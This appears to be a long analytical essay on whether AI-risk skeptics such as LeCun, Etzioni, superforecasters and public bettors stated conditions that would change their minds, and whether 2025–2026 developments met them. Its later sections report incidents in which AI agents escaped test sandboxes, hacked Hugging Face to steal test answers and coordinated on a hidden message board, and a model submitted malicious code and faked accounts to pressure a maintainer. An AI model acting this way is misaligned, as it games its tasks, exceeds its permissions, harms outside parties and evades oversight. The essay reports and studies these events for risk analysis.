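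LeCun also compared Leike to someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on how to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers made jets safe by improving real engines over decades, which they could not have started doing before anyone had invented the turbojet. On this view, AI safety work cannot start until there is a design to work on.

Read literally, the condition is easy to meet, because LeCun has his own design. He published an outline in 2022, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how it would work. The central part of the design is a world model, which predicts what state the world would be in after a possible action, given its present state. A machine with a good world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing one that leads to its goal. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless because most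 of the detail is unpredictable, so LeCun's system learns a simplified description that leaves out such detail and makes its predictions in those terms.

LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, and raised a reported $1 billion for it (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His written condition was only "the beginning of a hint" of a design, and a design that attracts that much money surely meets it. He presumably meant a design that someone had shown to work, which is a stricter and more sensible condition.

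His other argument, made in February 2024, was about size. He put a cat's brain at 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections, and treated each connection as equivalent to a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a language model. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. He argued that if AI had reached the size of a cat's brain and was still not as smart as a cat, it was missing "something conceptually big". Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) objects that a living connection between neurons is much more complicated than a parameter. A reader of the blog added that a cat also needs its neurons for moving, seeing and hearing, so a language model of the same size should have more capacity free for thinking.

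The calculation is less comforting than LeCun intended. If computers are already powerful enough and only an idea is missing, machines could become smarter than cats soon after someone has that idea.

### What would count as smarter than a cat?

LeCun named no test for cat-level intelligence, but psychologists' experiments on animals could supply one. In 2019, Matthew Crosby and colleagues rebuilt some of these experiments in a simulated arena for a contest called the Animal-AI Olympics. Entrants had to complete tasks such as finding food behind barriers, without knowing the exact tasks in advance. In a version for robots, a robot could have to find its way around a home it had never seen, avoid damage, and remember a week later what it had learned, with no more practice than a cat gets.

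To match a cat, a robot should also have to learn from people the way a pet does. A Language Log reader described a cat that needed only a day or two to learn not to walk on a computer keyboard, and that noticed the reader's wife was less strict about it. A robot that learned a household rule that fast, and worked out who enforces it, would have a strong claim to cat-level intelligence.

Published results from 2025 were well short of this. Assran and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of video of robot arms. It then controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. For each movement, it predicted the results of many possible actions and chose the action whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. It picked up and moved unfamiliar objects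 in 65% to 80% of attempts, but took about 16 seconds to plan each action.

Other engineers have added robot control to models that already handle language and images. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered. Its training included data from about 100 other homes. This task is harder than moving a cup in a laboratory, and the robot used the kind of model that LeCun considers a dead end. However, it did only a few kinds of chores, and people had first demonstrated each one many times.

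LeCun said in July 2026 that robots were still not nearly as smart as a cat. If the condition requires a working machine that smart, it has not been met.

### Did LeCun's criterion move?

LeCun has kept cat-level intelligence as his benchmark, but his account of what language models can't do has changed. In October 2024, he said that they could seem to reason when they were merely regurgitating information from their training. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

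This is a large exception, since proving an open theorem requires reasoning and writing a long program requires planning. LeCun had given a reason for it before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In the conversation with Manyika, published in the first half of 2026, he noted, as other critics had, that a computer can check proofs and programs. He also said that systems that search through many candidate answers are "no longer pure LLMs". Both points help explain why AI succeeded first in mathematics and software. Neither justifies his claim that the leading systems of 2024 could not reason or plan, which he does not appear to have withdrawn. He now describes the gap between AI and animals more narrowly, as a gap in planning and in understanding the physical world.

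So LeCun has kept the condition and quietly reduced the capability claim that supported it. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked the servers of outside companies. The models did this with no more understanding of the physical world than LeCun credits them with, so a machine can be dangerous without the abilities that make a cat clever. Hacking takes skill with software, which is one of his two exceptions.

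In Seoul, LeCun gave other reasons not to worry. He called an AI takeover science fiction, said that developers can adjust language models to avoid dangerous answers, and argued that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He also expects gradual progress in several fields rather than the sudden appearance of a machine able to dominate people. None of these reasons depends on whether AI has reached cat-level intelligence, so he might not change his view of the danger even if a robot passed every test above.

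### Etzioni's four canaries

Etzioni had used AI's failures as reassurance before. In 2014, as head of the Allen Institute for AI, he answered warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by arguing that they confused intelligence with autonomy. He added that programs could not even pass science tests for fourth-graders (University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reproduces the passage). He did not say that he would worry if a program passed one. In 2019 his own institute's program, Aristo, answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science test.

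In February 2020, Etzioni's *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, in MIT Technology Review, named four developments that would warn of a breakthrough. He called them "canaries in the coal mines of AI". Until they began to appear, he wrote, Ng was "entirely correct" in his comparison with Mars. That October, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he said that such signs would show AI was "a lot closer than we thought", and that without them the danger would remain hypothetical and decades or perhaps centuries away.

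He did not require all four. By his wording, a single dead canary is a warning.

The sign that most interested Etzioni was AI that formulates its own learning problems. He compared machine learning systems to baby penguins, which eat fish that their parents have caught and chewed. People chose the problem and prepared the data, and the machine only did the "last mile", finding statistical patterns. He told Stanford HAI that the sign would be met when a program could decide what to learn, label the data and write the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the program's answers are.

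AI systems have since done much of this. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the scoring rules for training simulated robots on 29 tasks, and its rules worked better than human experts' on 83% of them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained a language model on programming problems it invented itself. The training rewarded it most for inventing problems it could solve only occasionally, and not at all for those it always or never solved, so it kept practicing near the limit of its ability. It then outscored comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-made examples.

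In both studies, people still chose the field and the overall goal, as they do in the AI-assisted research at Anthropic. METR's November 2026 assessment attributed most of a doubling in the pace of progress there to help from AI, but that estimate covers well-specified tasks. When Kapoor's group gave an agent an open research question, it did the engineering well but made poor research decisions. The practical version of the condition, which Etzioni described to Stanford HAI, has largely been met. The version in the article, which gives the example of a teenager who decides to learn to drive to be independent of their parents, has not. Nobody has shown a machine that decides to learn something for its own reasons, and many people would be alarmed by one that did.

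In the article, the condition for self-driving cars is met only when they drive as well as people do, including in odd situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. In the October interview, Etzioni said that fully autonomous cars were further away than people had thought. A week later Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

Waymo's driverless cars now have a better crash record than human drivers. In a 2024 study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. They found two claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers, and nine for property damage, compared with about 78. Waymo reported that by September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles and had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in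 the same areas. These are the company's own comparisons, and the distance is still too short to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have been involved in only one or two over that distance.

Waymo's cars still have trouble with unusual situations. In December 2025 the company recalled its software after cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and later that month a power cut in San Francisco left many of its taxis stuck at dark traffic lights. But Etzioni's condition was human-level driving, and human drivers can also do badly in a blackout. Waymo has met that condition within the mapped cities where it operates. Etzioni didn't specify whether he meant a car that can go anywhere a person can, and if he did, the condition hasn't been met.

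One of Etzioni's conditions for concern was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors and cope with the unexpected across most of a doctor's job. By 2020 AI could already read some medical images better than people, but that did not meet his condition.

Tu and colleagues (2025) at Google had their AI system AMIE and 20 primary care doctors interview actors playing patients in 159 cases. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate. But the conversations were by text, which suits a language model better than a doctor, and the actors followed scripts.

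Diagnosis is harder when a chatbot has to get the details from a real patient. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people in Britain read a description of a medical case and tried to decide what might be wrong, some with a chatbot and some without. When the models were given the case directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot, because they left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions.

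AI has helped most clearly in clinics where a human remains in charge. In nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who had an OpenAI-based assistant checking their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system renew some routine prescriptions by itself. Renewing prescriptions is a small part of a doctor's job, as reading images was in 2020. AI can now do several of the parts Etzioni listed, but no system does the whole job, so the sign is partly met.

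After Amazon's Alexa failed his trophy question, Etzioni wrote that the fourth canary would be an Alexa able to hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. ChatGPT could do this by the end of 2022, and GPT-4 could do it well in March 2023. Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models in 2025.

His canary required only a good conversation, and that condition was met more than three years ago. He had a separate, harder test for real intelligence. He told Stanford HAI that it would require a careful Turing test, starting with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. GPT-4 scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT.

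### Would there be ample time?

Etzioni wrote that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and agree on red lines. His argument for waiting depends on this claim. If it is wrong, even canaries that work perfectly might give warning too late to act on.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the "AI 2027" forecast, attacked the sentence within days. *Response to Oren Etzioni* argues that Etzioni contradicts himself by looking for signs that superintelligence is "around the corner" and then promising plenty of time after they appear. Kokotajlo thought that human-level AI would be close by the time machines could do a doctor's job, and that making it safe could take many years and would need more than an off-switch. Writing in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, he compared Etzioni to someone who wants to fund disease control only after a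 local outbreak.

The contradiction is less complete than Kokotajlo makes it sound. To someone who had thought human-level AI was centuries away, "a lot closer" could still mean thirty years away. But Etzioni didn't estimate how much time would remain or how long the work would take, so he had no basis for calling the time ample. Kokotajlo accepted more of the list than his tone suggests. He agreed that machines formulating their own learning problems would be a real warning, and he too thought this probably wouldn't happen within ten years.

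*Canary* is also an odd word for two of the signs. A canary is useful because it dies while the miners are still healthy, but a machine that can do everything a doctor does, in circumstances nobody anticipated, would already be close to human level. Etzioni had rejected the full Turing test as a canary for this reason.

The problem with his favorite sign is that it shortens the time left before superintelligence, because a system that can formulate learning problems can help build its successor. Anthropic's faster progress is an early example. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research. That would be about four years after the first of his signs appeared. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 as their median date for a lower milestone,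 if it comes this century, which would make the gap at least 27 years.

*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post from the week the article appeared, makes a better argument for Etzioni's optimism than any he gave. It suggests that companies could not put driverless cars and AI doctors into practical use without first solving limited versions of the safety problem. That seems true of Waymo, which spent years testing its cars before it removed the drivers. The post acknowledges that such solutions may not carry over to more general systems. For example, OpenAI can't learn how to keep an agent inside its test environment from the methods that keep a taxi from hitting a cyclist.

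The first years after AI met Etzioni's dialogue condition have not been encouraging. More than three years passed between GPT-4 and the escapes of July 2026, and Harvard Gazette notes that OpenAI's investigation found further breakouts. A containment system is not an off-switch, and Etzioni never promised that three years would be enough. But he had imagined people using that time to make AI controllable, and the leading companies used it to make AI much more capable while their controls still failed in tests.

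A more systematic list might have helped. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) borrowed Etzioni's metaphor but proposed that groups of experts map how AI milestones depend on one another. A milestone that many others depend on makes a good canary, because it comes early and allows progress in several directions at once. Etzioni picked his four canaries by judgment and called them illustrative. He did not say which should come first or what each would make possible.

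### What Etzioni says now

At an event early in 2026, Etzioni disagreed with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had described AI as a new digital species. Etzioni said AI agents were "still tools", though powerful ones, and that an agent that saves an hour and a half on one request may produce garbage on a nearly identical one (GeekWire). He was worried about agents reading text planted by an attacker, and about thousands of agents flooding local elections with fake media. In August, in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (Etzioni, 2026), he agreed with Gates that AI was displacing young workers first.

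These concerns are consistent with his earlier ones. In 2020 he said that fear of superintelligence obscured existing problems such as employment, and he was already warning about AI-made forgeries. The word "tools" also recalls his 2014 remark that an AI acting for its own purposes would be like a calculator starting its own calculations. His calm seems to rest on the belief that AI will not act for its own purposes, and only the first of his canaries comes close to testing that. A machine can drive, diagnose and converse without wanting anything, so the deaths of the other three canaries need not change his mind, although he tells readers in his article that they should change theirs.

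Etzioni does not appear to have said publicly whether any of the warning signs he called canaries has appeared. His silence is more notable than it would be after a passing remark, because a list of warning signs is meant to be checked and he still writes a regular column on AI.

In October 2026 Etzioni debated the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who had written one of the books on superintelligence that the 2020 article was meant to answer. They disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error caused the OpenAI escape, according to *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (Etzioni, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had blamed rogue agents for his company's breach, while Anthropic blamed human error for its own. But Etzioni and Tegmark agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, and that AI systems should have only the access they need. Limiting access in this way is close to the red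 lines that Etzioni had said people would have ample time to draw.

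## What skeptical forecasters said would change their minds

Etzioni attached no numbers to his warning signs. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked eleven skeptics to estimate how likely various developments were, mostly by 2030, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if each one happened. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports their estimates, which are more precise than the conditions most skeptics have stated.

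### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited the skeptics from a forecasting tournament it had run in 2022, where each had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The institute matched them with eleven people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the eleven.

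The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read each other's arguments, debated on a private forum, and met in pairs on video calls every two weeks, where each had to summarize the other's view. By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain how little they agreed.

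The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously, not to the skeptics' arguments. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. The two groups also disagreed about a less extreme outcome. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median worried participant gave 32%.

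These skeptics did care about the danger. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people miserable, not far below the worried group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the institute asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the skeptics.

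### How the study scored a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. The participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's answers implied if the event didn't happen.

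They scored the questions in two ways. The *value of information* is how far the answer should move one person's estimate, on average. A question about an event that would greatly alarm someone scores low if that person is almost sure the event won't happen. The *value of discrimination* is how much closer two people's estimates should get, on average, once both know the answer.

The best crux by the second measure was whether evaluators would find that AI models had certain dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael:

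| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before knowing the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance that evaluators would find the abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The study's own measure is logarithmic, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a move from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the crux would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

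Blake and Yael would disagree more if the abilities appeared by 2030. They would come closer to agreeing only if the abilities did not appear, mostly because Yael would be less worried. The same is true of the two groups' medians. The study's best crux was good mainly because it might reassure the worried group, rather than alarm the skeptics.

Several things explain why no question did better. Events before 2030 provide limited evidence about the seventy years after it. By Carlsmith's rule, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect their estimate to change much. The two sides may also have interpreted the same questions differently. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a skeptic might picture a model that technically passes a laboratory test, while a worried participant might picture one that defies a government.

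The numbers are also unstable. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second ten times as large as the first. When participants spent an hour on it instead of ten minutes, the median skeptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe after such disasters rose from 0.32% to 1.3%, while the median worried participant's fell from 37% to 17%.

### The crux on dangerous abilities

The question named ARC Evals, the group now called METR. It asked whether, by 31 December 2030, this group "or a project with similar objectives" would conclude that "state-of-the-art AI models have the ability" to do all of the following:

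- "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", which the rules explain as making workable plans to copy themselves without direct human help;
- "effectively acquire resources", meaning whatever they need to keep running and to make copies;
- "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'", meaning outside a controlled environment.

Evaluators had to show this under real conditions or in a close simulation, and could apply their own standard of what was "effective".

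The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median skeptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, ten times their usual estimate. An appendix to the study reports a smaller rise, to 0.25%, which is also the median answer to a ten-minute version of the question. By either figure, the typical skeptic said they would become more worried but would still think catastrophe very unlikely.

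Two skeptics would have raised their forecasts much further, to 5%. One of them, called Kim in the study, had started at 0.02% and wrote that "an AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing", because a single mistake or one angry person could release a program that nobody could track down. Another skeptic, James, replied that models might only barely have the abilities, that the question didn't require them to harm anyone, and that a positive finding would make people work harder on safeguards. A few of the worried participants also said they would become less worried. One would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system willing to show testers such abilities was probably on their side.

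The skeptics' answers fit their general distrust of theory. They said arguments with many steps are usually wrong about the future, and that real demonstrations would move them more. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that worried people rely on theory because they are predicting a break with history and have to explain why it will come, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another reader replied that this may explain why the arguments are long, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

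### The other conditions

The table gives the median skeptic's answers for six of the questions. Without any of these events, the median skeptic put the risk at about 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Problem or one of a few others as famous | 20% | 0.12% | Happened in September 2026 |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 1% | 1% | At most partly met by the July 2026 incidents |
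| A developer tries to disable a model that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | The behavior has occurred; the response is unclear |
| AI changes the result of an election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | No known case |
| AI causes two disasters, the second ten times as large | 0.25% | 1.3% | No known case |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | Due in 2030 |

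As the first row shows, these skeptics differed from the colleagues Aaronson complained about. They said in 2023 that AI solving a Millennium Problem would barely change their risk estimate, although they thought it twice as likely as the worried participants did. They also gave a 70% chance that AI would write long programs without bugs by 2030, and said that this wouldn't change their estimate either. They could therefore stay calm when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without changing their stated conditions for concern.

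The most informative question for the skeptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. If prominent safety researchers became much less worried, the median skeptic wouldn't change their forecast at all. One explained that since these researchers had failed to convince the skeptics in 2023, a later change in their views shouldn't count for much. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants meant that people they trust would change their minds only for a good reason. That is sensible, but it makes other superforecasters' views a poor warning sign, because if they all wait for each other, they are in the same position as the students in the smoke experiment Yudkowsky describes.

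### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 skeptics saw a real incident close to what the study had described. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI was giving an unreleased model a cybersecurity test with the model's safeguards turned off. Instead of solving the test, the model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the model was its own and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

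The attack on Hugging Face was larger than it first seemed. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarizes METR's investigation, which found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, trying to work out how to get past the test. OpenAI traced the behavior back to May, more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report.

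A second incident happened the same month, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the incident in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said no harm resulted.

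These incidents don't clearly meet the crux. OpenAI's agents gained access to another company's systems and data, which is one way of acquiring resources. They also ran a secret message board, which is a step toward evading control, but surviving a determined attempt to switch them off would be much harder. Stealing test answers doesn't show that a model can copy itself and keep the copies running. The crux also requires an evaluator to reach a conclusion about all three abilities. METR's review doesn't do this, because OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

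But a skeptic shouldn't wait for the formal answer. If they gave the whole event a 1% chance by the end of 2030 and see part of it happen by the middle of 2026, they have reason to think the rest is more likely. By their own forecast, they should then think catastrophe is more likely too.

The July attack went beyond the crux in one respect, because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without being told to. Blake had complained that the question covered only whether evaluators could push a model into displaying these abilities in an artificial setting, and would have given far lower odds to a model using them "unprompted, in the wild".

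Blake had also said in advance how much such an event would matter. In April 2023 one of the study's moderators described a model that hacks bank accounts and spends the money on computing power, just to get better at predicting text. Another asked about a model that is told to book a dinner and starts copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Blake answered that a case like the dinner booking would be only somewhat useful as a crux, because such behavior was already plausible and an early scare might reduce the risk by prompting people to act. Proof of real physical harm would move Blake "marginally", and harm that continued or grew would count for more. A calm response from Blake to the July attack would therefore be consistent with these answers, but a standard that requires people to be harmed repeatedly provides very little warning.

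### LeCun's "leaky" sandboxes

LeCun told Fortune on 1 October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He said the incidents were totally preventable and that many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

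People without LeCun's record of dismissing AI risk have described the attack similarly. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, as saying that the agent was asked to do something and did it by cheating, so it had "not gone rogue". OpenAI's account partly supports this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company says the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, which is very different from plotting for purposes of their own. LeCun is probably also right that better containment would have prevented this particular attack.

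OpenAI had asked the agents to solve a test, but not to steal the answers from another company or organize the theft on a secret message board. This fits the usual argument for concern, that a capable system will pursue an assigned goal by means its makers would have forbidden, although in this case people were able to stop it.

OpenAI concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, CyberScoop reports, meaning that the models' behavior was at fault as well as the sandboxes. Its investigation also found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behavior. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, according to Axios. A better sandbox would contain such agents without changing this learned behavior.

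A leak can't explain the Claude incident, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. The test is still weak evidence of how Claude behaves for ordinary users, because the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have been better behaved or just more suspicious.

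LeCun's criticism of the companies is also hard to reconcile with his lack of concern. His comparison with jets in Seoul assumed that companies would follow proper safety standards, but by his own account many of them don't know the basics. Several skeptics in the 2023 study relied on similar assumptions. James thought experts underestimated how extensive the "guardrails" would be, and Blake mentioned the hope that people wouldn't release a car without working brakes. If the sandboxes were as bad as LeCun says, these skeptics have less reason to be calm.

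The incidents count against LeCun's reasons for calm, but they don't meet any condition he set. He never said that an escape would worry him, so he has not gone back on a commitment.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

The skeptics came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Their median estimates for a lesser AI catastrophe were 2.13% and 12%.

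By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with the results. On four measures of AI progress, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened, and superforecasters had given the lower ones:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
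| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the olympiad gold medal was 2035, ten years too late. The experts' was 2030.

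These are bad misses, but four results are not much evidence, especially since all four depended on progress in the same kind of model. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters tend to expect slow change, which helped them on other questions. For example, both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but the superforecasters were less so. Neither group's typical member did better than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

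The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. A clear correlation in either direction would have helped show whose estimate of AI risk to trust. Without one, nobody can use the olympiad result to show that 0.38% is too low, or the superforecasters' general reputation to show that it is right.

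The misses still count against the argument, made by several skeptics, that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. James said that his view would be substantially different if the question were about the next century or the one after. For these skeptics, AI advancing faster than forecast is evidence about risk as well as ability. It matters less to others in the group who thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult for any AI.

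Superforecasters may now expect faster progress. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, they gave a slightly earlier median date than the experts did for AI that beats top professionals, if it comes this century. That forecast is about ability, and the two studies' risk estimates date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't reflect the events of 2026. Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030, including whether the superforecasters have become worried.

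## Public bets and prediction scorecards

A bet is a stricter record of a prediction than a remark, because two people agree on what has to happen, by when, and who will decide whether it did. The odds also indicate how confident each of them is, since someone who risks $3 to win $1 will lose money on average unless they win at least three times in four. Several AI skeptics have made such bets. They lost two outright, and in two more the skeptic has admitted that he will probably lose.

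### Two bets that skeptics lost

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has long argued against a sudden AI takeover, bet in 2020 that the GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) opened that August, two months after GPT-3 became available to outside developers, and resolved as "No". The site's forecasters ultimately put his chance of winning at 0.1%. The question's record does not include the stake or a comment from Hanson.

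In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both studied trends in AI, offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. Their milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* included high scores on several benchmarks, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could empty a dishwasher at close to human speed without breaking anything, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if at most one of the milestones was met by the end of 2025.

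Both men conceded and paid in 2023, more than two years early. One of them explained that their timelines had been too long and that they hadn't thought the milestones through. These mistakes were related, because any two successes would decide the bet, so the two easiest items on the list mattered most, and those were exam-style benchmarks. The robot and Tesla items made the list look much more demanding than it was.

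Both have also bet on AI's side, Barnett against Bryan Caplan and Besiroglu against Daniel Litt.

### Caplan's exams

Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, gave ChatGPT his fall 2022 midterm in labor economics, and it got D. In Caplan's *AI Bet!*, he writes that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. He and Barnett agreed on these terms:

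- By 30 January 2029, an AI that Barnett chooses will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each.
- Caplan will grade them as he grades his students. If the AI gets an A on at least five, he owes Barnett $500, and otherwise Barnett owes him $500.
- Barnett can appeal against an unfair grade or a flawed exam to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam.

Barnett paid his $500 up front in January 2023. Three months later, GPT-4 took Caplan's midterm, which ChatGPT had nearly failed, and scored 73 out of 100. That was an A and would have been the fourth-best result in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years, and had given even odds of an A by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.

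Caplan first suspected contamination, since he had published the questions and answers on his blog. Friends assured him that GPT-4's training data was too old to include them. He then gave GPT-4 a new midterm from a different course, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90. The post begins with the story of Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds. Caplan was right to retest a suspect result with fresh questions and to accept the answer.

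Caplan did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. Barnett was also cautious in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, because GPT-4 did not earn the A by a wide margin and could do worse on five more exams.

A reader pointed out the flaw in Caplan's reasoning in a comment on the original bet, before GPT-4 exposed it. If most new technologies disappoint, someone who always predicts disappointment will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that transforms the world.

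### Litt's mathematics papers

In March 2025 Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known for pushing back against hype, bet Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025. The AI would have to work autonomously, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave 3:1 odds, so he must have thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. Eleven months later he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

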